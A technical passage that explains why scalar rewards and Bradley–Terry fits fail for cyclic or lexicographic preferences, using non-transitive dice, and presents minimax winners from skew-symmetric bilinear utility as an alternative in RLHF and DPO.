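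A designer could approximate this goal by rewarding the number rolled and adding a small bonus for a 6. With a bonus of 0.06, B is worth 3.51 and the other two 3.5, so the agent picks the right die. But if a fourth die averages 3.505 and has no 6, the goal ranks it first while the reward still ranks B first. A smaller bonus would fix that case but fail on another die with an average closer to 3.5. In any one finite problem, a small enough bonus gives the right policies, but no single bonus works in all of them.

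In the other example, some trajectories are disasters, and any risk of one is unacceptable. A policy with no chance of disaster gets its ordinary expected score, and any other policy gets β·e^x, where x is its chance of disaster and β is a negative number below every ordinary score. (The signs printed in the paper are inconsistent. With a positive β, more risk would be better.) If β = −1 and the ordinary score is 1 for a fast delivery and 0 for a slow one, a policy with a 1 per cent chance of disaster scores about −1.01 and one with a 2 per cent chance scores about −1.02. A slow delivery with no risk therefore beats a fast one with any risk.

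This goal is consistent, so it has a best policy. It violates independence, because once there is a 1 per cent chance of disaster, fast and slow deliveries score the same. It also violates continuity. A safe slow delivery ranks between a safe fast one and a disaster, but no gamble between the safe fast delivery and the disaster is exactly as good as the safe slow delivery.

An ordinary reward would need a finite penalty for disaster. With a penalty of a million, the agent would accept a disaster risk of up to about one in a million for a fast delivery. Using a finite penalty may be sensible, but it changes the agent's goal.

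*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a tidier version. It keeps completeness, transitivity and independence, and adds a condition called Safety First: any chance of the disaster, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. Lotteries are then ranked by their chance of staying safe, and expected reward only breaks ties. Unlike the previous version, this one prefers fast to slow when the risks are equal. It builds on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem, which shows that dropping continuity alone gives a list of numbers compared in order, as a dictionary compares words letter by letter.

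This answers the problem of the cancer patient whose death ought to count as infinitely bad. But outside simple models, two policies almost never have exactly the same risk, so the second number would almost never affect the choice. A designer might respond by treating nearly equal risks as equal. The employer who ignored small differences in IQ used the same kind of rule, and it can bring cycles back.

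Fixed limits on risk cause worse problems than either version. Suppose a driver wants the fastest trip with at most a 1 per cent chance of an accident. A mountain pass saves an hour, but it is open half the time and carries a 2 per cent risk. The other road has no risk. Before leaving, the best plan is to take the pass whenever it is open, for an overall risk of exactly 1 per cent. If the driver arrives and finds the pass open, that plan now has a 2 per cent risk and breaks the limit. The best plan is then to take the pass with probability one half, which was not the best plan before leaving. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such constraints can violate both independence and continuity.

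### Preferences over time and the reward hypothesis

In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, the idea that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Bowling and colleagues set out to settle it by listing the exact conditions a goal must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold.

The four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions are not quite enough to guarantee the kind of reward that ordinary reinforcement learning uses, which depends only on the latest step. They guarantee a number for each complete history, and a designer can always define the reward for a step as the change in that number. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

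For that, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition about time. Take any two futures, and put the same step t in front of both. The condition requires the gap in value between them to change by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that is the same for every pair of futures. They manage to state this using preferences alone. In numbers, if u is the value of a history, it requires

u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B)).

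Let B be the empty history, with value zero, and let r(t) be the value of step t by itself. The equation becomes u(t followed by A) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(A), which is the reward plus the discounted future value. The five conditions hold if and only if such a reward and discount exist. The discount can vary between steps. A step with a discount of zero effectively ends an episode, because nothing after it affects the value.

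The factor γ(t) cannot be negative, so a past step can shrink or remove a preference but cannot reverse it. An earlier paper, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), used a similar condition called memorylessness. Bowling and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent if the discount may also exceed 1.

A goal can fail the fifth condition and still have a best policy. In one example they discuss, an agent makes two choices and should choose differently each time, either left then right or right then left. The first choice therefore reverses the preference between left and right for the second. An agent that remembers its first choice can achieve this goal, and a reward that depends on that choice can express it. Recording the first choice in the state solves the problem. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) found that rewards without such memory cannot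 express some tasks, and gave efficient algorithms for determining which.

Adding memory doesn't fix every goal, though. Bowling and colleagues trace the variance example to the fifth condition and say that a richer state overcomes the problem. A reward that depends on the first payment could make the agent add 1 only after a 0. But the goal also violates consistency. It ranks a certain 2 above a certain 1, yet mixing each evenly with a certain 1 reverses the order, since the first mixture scores 0.75 and the second scores 1, as found above. A reward with memory reproduces the plan made at the start but not the agent's later preference for changing it.

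### Rewards that grow without limit

Even an ordinary scalar reward can fail to rank policies if the run never ends and future rewards are not discounted. In the three-state example, where the agent keeps returning to the start, always going left has a value of 3.79 when γ = 0.9, 39.8 when γ = 0.99, and infinity when γ = 1. Always going right also has infinite value at γ = 1, even though it reaches the good state only a quarter as often. Every policy then has the same infinite total.

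A slightly different loop has no best policy. Suppose an agent earns a point for each lap but collects its points only when it leaves. Leaving after ten laps is better than leaving after nine, eleven is better than ten, and so on, but never leaving earns nothing. If the agent instead leaves with probability q after each lap, it collects 1/q points on average, so a smaller q is always better as long as q stays above zero. This example has the same structure as the tax office, except that the values have no upper bound.

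Discounting gives both loops a best policy. If γ = 0.9 per lap, the agent with the points should leave after nine or ten laps, which are equally good. A fixed number of steps would also work, and the theorem about consistent preferences assumes one.

Bowling and colleagues compare policies over endless runs without discounting. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its expected total reward so far is never lower. Going left earns 0.4 per step on average and going right earns 0.1, so the expected total for left eventually becomes higher and stays higher. They prove that a policy with a higher average reward per step is always better in this sense.

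However, the rule cannot compare every pair of policies. Suppose one policy earns 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and another earns 1, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Their running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4, 6 and 1, 3, 3, 5, 5. The lead changes at every step, so under the rule neither policy is at least as good as the other. In the points example, the rule can compare the plans, but there is still no best one because adding one more lap to any plan makes it better.

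### Outcomes that cannot be compared

Two policies that a rule cannot rank are incomparable, which is different from being equally good. Someone who can't choose between a fast route and a safe one usually still can't after the fast route becomes a minute faster. If the two routes had been equally good, saving that minute would have made the fast route better.

Incomparability violates completeness, the first of the four conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out both incomparability and the idea that some values have no common unit. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that incomparability is often a reasonable response to a conflict between objectives. The usual practice is to discard such comparisons, which loses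 the information that the objectives conflict there.

Some preference models let the judge give one of four answers: the first trajectory is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they can't be compared. These models assume that the answers reflect a separate score for each objective. One trajectory is clearly better only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. There is then usually no single best policy, only a set of undominated policies, meaning those for which no other policy is clearly better. If the objectives are speed and safety, this set can range from the most cautious policy to the fastest, with many in between.

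A set like this may be what a designer wants, since it leaves the choice between speed and safety to a person. It is less useful to an agent acting alone. Suppose the agent swaps the fast route for the safe one, and then swaps that for a version of the fast route that takes a minute longer. The agent can't compare the two routes in either swap, but it ends up with a worse route than it started with. To avoid this, it has to remember what it has already turned down.

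Policies can be incomparable even when a judge can rank every trajectory. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) considers four trajectories ranked from best to worst. One policy produces them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and another with 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. If the trajectories are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first policy's expected value is higher by 0.2. If they are worth 10, 9, 8 and 1, the second's is higher by 0.4. Both sets of values fit the judge's ranking, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which policy is better.

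They therefore call one policy better than another only if it does better under every set of numbers that fits the order, and they call a policy optimal if no other is better. For a complete order, this is stochastic dominance, which could not rank the three dice. It cannot rank their random mixtures either, because a better mixture would need a higher average roll, and all the dice and mixtures average 3.5. Every policy therefore counts as optimal.

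Asking for more than a ranking helps less as the number of objectives grows. In the 2026 paper, the four kinds of answer reveal the sum of the scores, so a designer can always find the policies that are best on the sum. With two objectives, a perfectly fitted model also yields policies that are best for some true weighting, though it may miss part of the range. With three, the comparisons no longer identify the separate objectives, and the guarantee weakens to approximate optimality for lopsided weightings. With more than three, there is no useful guarantee for lopsided weightings.

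## What happens when a scalar reward is fitted to cyclic preferences?

No scalar reward can reproduce a preference cycle, because r(A) would have to be higher than itself. A program that fits rewards to comparisons will still return the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Those scores depend on both the preferences and which comparisons were collected.

### What the fitted scores have to match

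Suppose a share w(x, y) of the comparisons are between x and y, and x wins a fraction P(x, y) of them. In a more compact form, the Bradley–Terry probability that x wins is σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Maximum likelihood chooses the scores that maximise

Σ w(x, y) [P(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + P(y, x) log σ(r(y) − r(x))],

where the sum runs over all pairs. If we raise r(x) slightly, this total changes at the rate

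Σ w(x, y) [P(x, y) − σ(r(x) − r(y))],

where the sum now runs over the opponents of x. At the maximum this rate is zero for every option. The fitted model therefore predicts the right total number of wins for each option, though it can be wrong about every single pair.

If all pairs are equally common, the weights cancel. Counting each option as half a win against itself adds the same amount to every total. The total for x is then f(r(x)), where f(s) is the sum of σ(s − r(y)) over all options y. Since f is increasing and the same for every option, an option with more wins gets a higher score.

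Ranking options by total wins is an old voting method called the Borda count, in which a candidate gets a point each time a voter ranks a rival below them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the matching condition back to Ernst Zermelo, whose work predates Bradley and Terry's.

A fit of this kind can fail to exist. For example, if one option never wins, its score falls without limit. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) restates a condition from 1957 that guarantees a fit: a chain of observed wins must lead from any option to any other. The scores are then unique, apart from a constant added to all of them. A cycle that includes every option always meets this condition, because following the cycle leads from any option to any other, so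 the fit exists and its scores are unique in the same sense.

### The fitted reward for the dice

Now suppose the three dice are the items to score and each pair plays equally often. A wins 25/36 of its games against B and 15/36 against C, for a total of 40/36. C's total is 21/36 + 15/36 = 36/36, and B's is 11/36 + 21/36 = 32/36. The fitted scores are 0.149 for A, 0 for C and −0.149 for B.

| Pair | Actual chance that the first die wins | Fitted chance |
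|---|---|---|
| A against B | 69% | 57% |
| B against C | 58% | 46% |
| C against A | 58% | 46% |

An agent that maximises this reward throws A, which loses to C in 7 games out of 12.

The fitted order, A then C then B, also gets two of the three pairs backwards. Any order must get at least one pair of a cycle wrong, but the order A, B, C would get only one wrong. The fit does worse because it matches each option's total across its pairs. A's large lead over B pushes A's score up and B's down, and C ends up between them although it beats A and loses to B.

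### Changing the mix of comparisons

The argument for total wins assumed that all pairs are equally common. If A–C pairs are instead w times as common as each of the other two, C overtakes A once w exceeds 5/3. At the threshold, A and C have equal scores. Matching B's total wins then requires a fitted chance of 16/36 for B against each of them, so the model predicts that A beats B in 20/36 of games. A actually wins 25/36, which is 5/36 more. The model predicts that A beats C in 18/36 of games, but A wins 15/36, which is 3/36 less, and these games count w times. The errors cancel when 5 = 3w.

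So C gets the highest score once A–C pairs are more than 5/3 times as common as each of the other pairs, which means they make up more than 5/11 of the data. If they make up 80 per cent and the other pairs 10 per cent each, the scores are 0 for C, −0.25 for A and −0.35 for B. The optimal policy under these scores is now to throw C, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Leaving one pair out altogether can put any of the dice on top.

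| Missing pair | Fitted order |
|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C |
| A and B | B, C, A |
| B and C | C, A, B |

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) makes the same point with three groups of voters. In each row of the table, the model reproduces the two observed win rates exactly, so an engineer who checked the fit against the data would find nothing wrong.

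With language models, the pairs often come from sampling two answers from the same model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that the fitted scores then match each answer's average win rate against that model's answers, so the reward favours whatever beats the policy that supplied the data. If the pairs are made by drawing dice at random, for example, A scores above C only if B makes up more than 3/13 of the draws. When nearly all the draws are of one die, the die that beats it gets the highest score, which is C when the draws are mostly A, A when they are mostly B, and B when they are mostly C.

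Munos and colleagues also prove that the fitted scores must depend somewhat on the mix of pairs in the data whenever the Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce the preferences exactly. Suppose the best fit is wrong about how often y beats z. It still matches y's average win rate, so its errors on y's other pairs must cancel this one. If the data now include z more often, the errors no longer cancel and the scores have to change. When the model can reproduce the preferences exactly, the true scores match every win rate, so with unlimited data the mix of pairs makes no difference.

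Near-duplicates also change the mix of comparisons. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model can word the same answer in many ways, and that the Borda count is sensitive to such copies. If we add two exact copies of C to the three dice and compare all pairs equally often, the totals become 70/36 for A, 74/36 for B and 72/36 for each of the three Cs. B moves from last place to first because there are more copies of the die it beats.

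The same sensitivity appears in direct preference optimisation. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with three answers in which raising the third answer's share of the samples from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the method's ranking of the other two. The reversal occurs even with unlimited data that cover every answer.

Such failures can also occur without a cycle, when a scalar reward fits the preferences but the policy is too restricted to represent it. In an example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. With ten comparisons of each pair, direct preference optimisation gives the best response a probability of 0.48, the highest of the three. With 50 comparisons of the other two responses and only five of each remaining pair, the best response's probability is 0.21, the lowest.

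### Would dropping the Bradley–Terry model help?

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses win rates directly. It maximises the policy's chance of beating an answer drawn from a fixed sampling distribution, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He et al., 2026) shows that the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its win rate against that distribution.

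That win rate is again a single number for each answer, so IPO has the same problem with cycles. On the dice, with a uniform reference policy, it favours A, B or C under the same sampling conditions as before. The fixed opponent makes the favoured answer depend on the data, and the Bradley–Terry formula is only one way of introducing that opponent.

Chen and colleagues prove that no single sampling distribution makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first in every problem that has one. For each such problem, some distribution works, but choosing it requires knowing the preferences. For cyclic preferences, they prove that a suitable distribution makes IPO give every member of the Smith set a higher probability than any option outside it. The Smith set is the smallest group of options whose members all beat everything outside the group. All three dice belong to it, so this guarantee does not help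 to choose among them.

### How reward-based training misses the minimax winner

One proposed answer to a cycle is the minimax winner, a random mixture of options that no single option beats on average. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in Theorem 2.4 of *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that there are preferences and a reference policy for which neither reward-based training nor direct preference optimisation produces the minimax winner.

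The counterexample has three options and a uniform reference policy. Option 1 has a margin of 0.4 over option 2, option 2 always beats option 3, and option 3 always beats option 1. The minimax winner plays options 1 and 2 with probability 5/12 each and option 3 with probability 1/6.

Option 2 has the most wins, so it gets the highest reward. Swamy and colleagues simplify the fitted scores to 1 for option 2 and 0 for the others, which makes the trained policy play options 1 and 3 equally often, whatever the size of the penalty. The minimax winner plays option 1 two and a half times as often as option 3. (The exact fit is about 0.42 for option 2, 0 for option 3 and −0.42 for option 1. This makes the mismatch worse, because the policy then plays option 1 least of all.)

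Direct preference optimisation never chooses the minimax winner, because the uniform policy always has a lower training loss. The minimax winner plays option 2 more often than option 3, which improves the prediction for that pair. But it also plays option 1 more often than option 3, by the same ratio, even though option 3 always beats option 1. This wrong prediction raises the logarithmic loss more than the right one lowers it.

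The theorem gives a case where these methods fail, but they succeed on some cycles. In rock–paper–scissors, every option has the same total, so an exact fit gives all three the same score. If the reference policy is uniform, training leaves it unchanged, and the uniform mixture is the minimax winner. But this success is fragile, because any small error in the scores breaks the tie.

Swamy and colleagues also tested three-option cycles in a simulation. Their simulated population had three groups, each with a preference about just one pair of options, and the group sizes set the margins. One agent learned from a reward model, a small neural network refitted after every 16 policy updates. Over 50 million steps, its policy typically ended up choosing a single option, far from the minimax winner. Their own method, which trains a policy against itself, came very close to the minimax winner across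 a range of group sizes.

The reward-based agent had some help. Its reward model kept learning from new comparisons as the policy changed, which in theory might have led it to the minimax winner on average. The agent also received a bonus for randomness 100 times larger than the other agent's. With a smaller bonus and less frequent refitting, it settled early on an arbitrary option, while more frequent refitting made training unstable. The paper proposes a rival method, so its baseline deserves some suspicion, but this result is expected because maximising any fixed set of scores leads to one option unless the top scores are exactly equal.

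### What the penalty does

With the usual penalty of weight β, the best policy chooses each option with probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β). Holliday and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation has the same solution when the policy can give each option any probability. For the equally sampled dice and a uniform reference policy, the formula gives these mixtures.

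| β | A | B | C | Die that beats the policy by most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | C, by 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 4% | 18% | C, by 0.12 |
| 1 | 38% | 29% | 33% | A, by 0.06 |
| Very large | 33% | 33% | 33% | A, by 0.07 |

A moderate penalty makes the policy much harder to beat, but all of these mixtures can still be beaten. At the best β, about 0.45, the policy still loses to both A and C by about 0.04. The penalty spreads probability around the reference policy without using any information about the cycle.

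Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) object in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that any improvement comes from staying closer to the pretrained model, which nobody has shown to reflect people's preferences. In the dice example, the uniform reference happens to be a fairly good policy. If the reference model almost always threw A, a strong penalty would make the trained policy almost always throw A too.

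### When no option beats all the others

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if there are no exact ties and no Condorcet winner, there is always a cycle. But a cycle can also exist when there is a Condorcet winner. For example, a fourth die that always rolled 7 would beat A, B and C, and the cycle among them would no longer matter to an agent that could choose the new die.

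Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested cyclic preferences on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The prompt asked for a favourite colour, and three equally large simulated groups ranked red, green and blue in a cycle, so there was no Condorcet winner. The researchers trained a reward model on 2,048 comparisons and then trained a policy, which ended up answering green every time. The groups' combined preferences were symmetric across the three colours, so only chance in the data or the training could have favoured green. A policy trained to find the minimax winner gave each colour about a third of the time.

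In an example from Munos and colleagues, a small shift in such a balance changes which answer the fitted reward selects. One group always prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and the last prefers 3 to 2, with each group indifferent about the remaining pairs. If the groups make up 33, 33.5 and 33.5 per cent of the population, the fitted reward selects answer 1. If they make up 34, 33 and 33 per cent, it selects answer 2. This change matters, unlike the harmless jump at a tie in the three-state example, because answer 2 beats answer 1 about two-thirds of the time in both populations.

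Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. Halpern and colleagues note that the fit then follows the Copeland rule, ranking options by how many pairwise contests they win. This puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one. But it leaves the three dice tied, so the penalised policy is the same as the reference policy. The majority vote discards the margins of victory, even though A's win over B is much larger than the other two.

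Without that step, the fit can miss a Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which A narrowly beats both B and C, while B beats C easily. For instance, if A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each rival and B wins 88 per cent of its comparisons with C, A's win rates add up to 1.20 and B's to 1.28, so the fitted reward prefers B. A designer could fairly call that a mistake, since A beats both rivals. In a cycle, every option loses to another, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that the mistake is choosing a single option at all, because a deterministic policy cannot express the lack of consensus.

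## Does allowing random choice restore a best policy?

Each of the three dice loses to one of the others, but an agent can also choose its die at random. If it throws A and B with probability 3/13 each and C with probability 7/13, no die beats it on average. Every finite set of policies, even one with cycles, has a mixture that no policy in the set beats on average, provided that the margin of a mixture is the average of the margins of its parts.

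### A utility for pairs of policies

The condition about averages is part of a theory of intransitive preferences that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn published in 1982. The theory, called skew-symmetric bilinear utility, gives a number φ(p, q) to each pair of policies, rather than one number to each policy as expected reward does. Policy p beats q when φ(p, q) is positive.

"Skew-symmetric" means that φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q). "Bilinear" means that randomly mixing policies on either side of a comparison averages their margins. For example, A has a margin of −6/36 over C and B has a margin of 6/36 over C, so an agent that tosses a coin between A and B has a margin of 0 over C. The earlier formula for comparing two dice, Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y), expands this utility into comparisons between single outcomes. Expected reward is the special case φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q).

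Brandl (2018), in *Zero-Sum Games in Social Choice and Game Theory*, sets out the three conditions that preferences must meet to have such a utility. One is continuity, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern required it. Another is convexity: a policy that beats q, and at least ties with r, must also beat any mixture of the two, and similar rules apply to losses and ties. The last is a symmetry condition, which makes the strength of a preference independent of the order in which someone compares the two policies. (Fishburn himself was unsure whether this was a testable claim or more of a convention.)

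These conditions include neither transitivity nor independence. Fishburn proved that if independence is added to continuity and convexity, preferences must follow expected reward and are therefore transitive. A theory that keeps continuity and convexity but allows cycles must therefore relax independence.

### The game between two policies

Two players each pick a policy without seeing the other's choice. The second player then pays the first the margin of the first player's policy over the second's. Gilbert and colleagues analysed planning problems as games of this kind in 2015. For the dice, the payments to the first player are as follows.

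| First player's die | Against A | Against B | Against C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 14/36 | −6/36 | −6/36 |
| B | −14/36 | 0 | 6/36 | −14/36 |
| C | 6/36 | −6/36 | 0 | −6/36 |

A player who has to commit to one die, and whose opponent knows which, loses at least 6/36. Mixtures remove this disadvantage. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, it does not matter who commits first, as long as both may choose at random. The largest average payment that the first player can guarantee equals the smallest to which the second player can hold it:

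max over p of min over q of φ(p, q) = min over q of max over p of φ(p, q).

This is the minimax theorem, and the common number v is the value of the game.

Here v must be zero. The first player can guarantee v. The second player can hold the first to v, and so can guarantee −v. Both players choose from the same policies, and swapping their roles only changes the sign of the payment, so each can guarantee whatever the other can, which gives v = −v.

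Some mixture p thus guarantees the first player at least zero, meaning that φ(p, q) is at least zero for every q, so no policy beats p on average. This p is the minimax winner. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) gave essentially this proof and called the mixture a von Neumann winner. *REBEL* (2024) traces the idea in voting theory to a 1965 work by Germain Kreweras.

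To confirm that a mixture is a minimax winner, we only need to compare it with the deterministic policies, because its margin over a random policy is an average of its margins over the deterministic ones. A policy's optimality gap is the margin by which its best opponent beats it. The gap is 6/36 for always throwing A or always throwing C, 14/36 for always throwing B, and zero for a minimax winner.

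### Calculating the mixture for three options

Let the agent throw A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, and write m(A, B) for A's margin over B. All three margins round the cycle are positive. The mixture's margins over the individual dice are

over A: c · m(C, A) − b · m(A, B)

over B: a · m(A, B) − c · m(B, C)

over C: b · m(B, C) − a · m(C, A).

None of these three margins may be negative. The agent cannot leave out any die. Without A, for instance, it would have to throw only B, because throwing C at all would make it lose to B, but then it would lose to A. So a, b and c are all positive. The average of the three margins, weighted by a, b and c, is the mixture's margin over itself, which is zero. Since the weights are positive and no margin is negative, each margin must be zero.

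Setting them to zero gives

a : b : c = m(B, C) : m(C, A) : m(A, B).

Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. For the dice, the ratio is 6 : 6 : 14, or 3 : 3 : 7, so the probabilities are 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13.

| Opponent | Contribution of the other two dice | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | B: 3/13 × (−14/36); C: 7/13 × 6/36 | 0 |
| B | A: 3/13 × 14/36; C: 7/13 × (−6/36) | 0 |
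| C | A: 3/13 × (−6/36); B: 3/13 × 6/36 | 0 |

C gets more than half the weight, even though it wins and loses only narrowly, because its small gains have to offset B's large losses to A. Against A, the agent loses 14/36 on each throw of B and gains 6/36 on each throw of C, so it needs seven throws of C for every three of B. If C's margins in both contests were halved, its weight would rise to 70 per cent. The reward fitted to equally common comparisons put A first, but the minimax winner throws A less than a quarter of the time.

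The 3 : 3 : 7 mixture is the only unbeaten mixture of the dice. *Pfaffians and Strategies for Integer Choice Games* (Evans and Wallach) uses an argument that also applies here. Suppose r is another unbeaten mixture. If r had a positive margin over any die, it would beat the 3 : 3 : 7 mixture, which throws every die some of the time. Nothing beats that mixture, so r must tie with every die. It then satisfies the same three equations, which have only one solution with probabilities that add up to one.

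When there is a Condorcet winner, the minimax winner puts all its weight on that option, because any mixture that sometimes plays something else loses to it. If there were a fourth die that always rolled 7, the agent would choose it every time and have no need to randomise.

### A reward that makes every die equally good

Once the opponent's mixture is fixed, finding the best reply is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Gilbert and colleagues set the reward for each final outcome to its margin over the opponent. For example, against an opponent that throws A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, rolling a 4 gives a reward of 6/18 and rolling a 3 gives −9/18. The best reply is A, with an average reward of 7/54, compared with 1/18 for C and −7/27 for B.

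If the opponent is the minimax winner, the rewards are as follows.

| Number rolled | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the minimax winner rolls it | 1/26 | 7/26 | 5/26 | 5/26 | 7/26 | 1/26 |
| Reward for rolling it | −25/26 | −17/26 | −5/26 | 5/26 | 17/26 | 25/26 |

Die A earns −25/26 with probability 1/6 and 5/26 with probability 5/6, which averages to zero. B and C also average zero. The minimax winner is therefore optimal under this scalar reward, but so is every other way of choosing among the dice. An agent that maximised this reward could settle on A alone and would then lose to C. To find the minimax winner's proportions, a learning algorithm has to adjust the opponent as well as the policy that responds to it.

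### More than three options

With more options, a minimax winner usually leaves some unused. Unless the margins satisfy some special equation, it uses an odd number of options, so with four dice, at least one is never chosen.

A best mixture that uses every option must tie with each of them, which gives one equation per option, with coefficients from the table of margins. This table is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns changes the sign of every entry. If the number of options is odd, the table's determinant must therefore be zero, so the equations have a solution other than all zeros. For an even number they usually don't. *Sample Complexity of Identifying the Nonredundancy of Nontransitive Games in Dueling Bandits* (2025) shows that every option can be indispensable only if their number n is odd and the table has rank n − 1. A random table of odd size almost always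 meets the rank condition.

Evans and Wallach give a general formula for the solution when n is odd. To find an option's weight, delete it and compute a quantity called the Pfaffian from the margins among the rest. With three options, only one pair remains, and the Pfaffian is simply its margin, which is the rule above. With five, the remaining options w, x, y and z give

φ(w, x)φ(y, z) − φ(w, y)φ(x, z) + φ(w, z)φ(x, y).

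The signs of these quantities alternate from one option to the next. If some weights are still negative, no unbeaten mixture uses all the options, and the agent has to search for one among smaller groups of options.

Brandl uses these facts to prove that every table of margins has a minimax winner. Solving the equations for a group with an odd number of options may give some negative weights, and the group may lose to options outside it. Reversing all the results of the options with negative weights, and of the outside options that beat the group, fixes both problems. Each odd group therefore supplies the minimax winner of some version of the game. With n options there are 2^(n−1) odd groups and also 2^(n−1) versions, since reversing a set of options has the same effect as reversing all the others. Without special coincidences, no two groups supply the winner of the same version, so every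 version has a winner, including the original.

For the dice, the four odd groups are A alone, B alone, C alone and all three together.

| Version of the game | Minimax winner |
|---|---|
| Original | A, B and C |
| All of A's results reversed | B |
| All of B's results reversed | C |
| All of C's results reversed | A |

Tables with coincidences are limits of tables without them, and their minimax winners are limits too.

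### How much small changes matter

Evans and Wallach were struck by how sharply the best mixture can change. In their game, two players each name a positive whole number. The player with the smaller number wins a dollar, unless the numbers differ by one, in which case the player with the larger number wins w dollars.

| Number named | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best mixture for w = 1.60 | 38% | 24% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
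| Best mixture for w = 1.70 | 2% | 36% | 24% | 36% | 2% |

A player who keeps the old mixture after w rises ten cents to 1.70 loses less than three cents a game to the best reply, even though the new optimal mixture nearly eliminates the number 1 and brings in the number 4. In general, if no margin changes by more than ε, the old minimax winner loses by at most ε, because its margin over any rival is an average of single margins, each of which has changed by at most ε. The jump makes the objective look ill-posed, but it is as harmless as the one at a tie in the three-state example. An engineer who estimates the margins from data may get the proportions badly wrong and still have a policy that is hard to beat.

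### Where randomising does not help

The proof assumes a finite number of options. Suppose instead that the players name whole numbers and the larger one always wins. Whatever mixture a player uses, some number N is so large that the mixture has less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching it, and an opponent who names N almost always wins. This game has no minimax winner. (Some infinite games do have one, and Evans and Wallach give an example in which the player should name i with probability 1/2^i.)

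Bilinearity is a stronger condition than the result needs. Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1971 that continuity and convexity guarantee an unbeaten mixture of finitely many options. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, use these two conditions to study group decisions without assuming transitivity.

Convexity fails in the earlier tax office example. Auditing half of all returns is better than auditing all or none of them, but auditing a quarter, which is a mixture of all and none, is better still. The office can already choose randomly, since its audit rate is a probability, yet it has no best policy. Allowing mixtures solves the problem of cycles, but not the problem of a goal whose value jumps at a boundary.

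### The agent has to stick to the plan

In the sequential version of the dice problem, the agent either throws A or moves on to choose between B and C. Gilbert and colleagues point out two ways to carry out the best mixture. The agent can pick one of the three plans at random at the start and follow it to the end, or it can throw A with probability 3/13 and, if it moves on, throw B with probability 3/10 and C with probability 7/10. Both methods give the same chances of each number.

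But once the agent reaches the second state, B beats C, the only other die available there, even though the best overall plan throws C in that state seven times out of ten. With ordinary rewards, every part of an optimal plan is itself optimal from the point where it begins. This optimality principle fails here, so an agent that reconsiders in the second state will throw B every time, and B loses to A.

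Gilbert and Spanjaard therefore assume a resolute agent, which chooses a whole plan at the start and keeps to it. Nobody can sell such an agent one die after another for a penny each, either. If it may choose from all mixtures, it also picks the minimax winner, which no die or mixture on offer beats. The agent is protected only while it keeps to its plan. If it compared the dice afresh after the random draw came up A, it would again pay to swap A for C.

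The optimality principle can also fail without cycles. Gilbert and Spanjaard illustrate this with a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. With probability 1/4, a person can choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. Most people who face the choice directly take the $3,000. But when people compare the whole plans in advance, most prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, so they plan to gamble.

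Weighted expected utility, a transitive special case of Fishburn's theory, can reproduce both answers. It scores each plan by the ratio of the expected values of two functions. With one choice of these functions, the certain $3,000 scores 0.81 and the gamble scores 0.80, but the whole plans score 0.15 and 0.20, respectively.

### Random plans are easier to find

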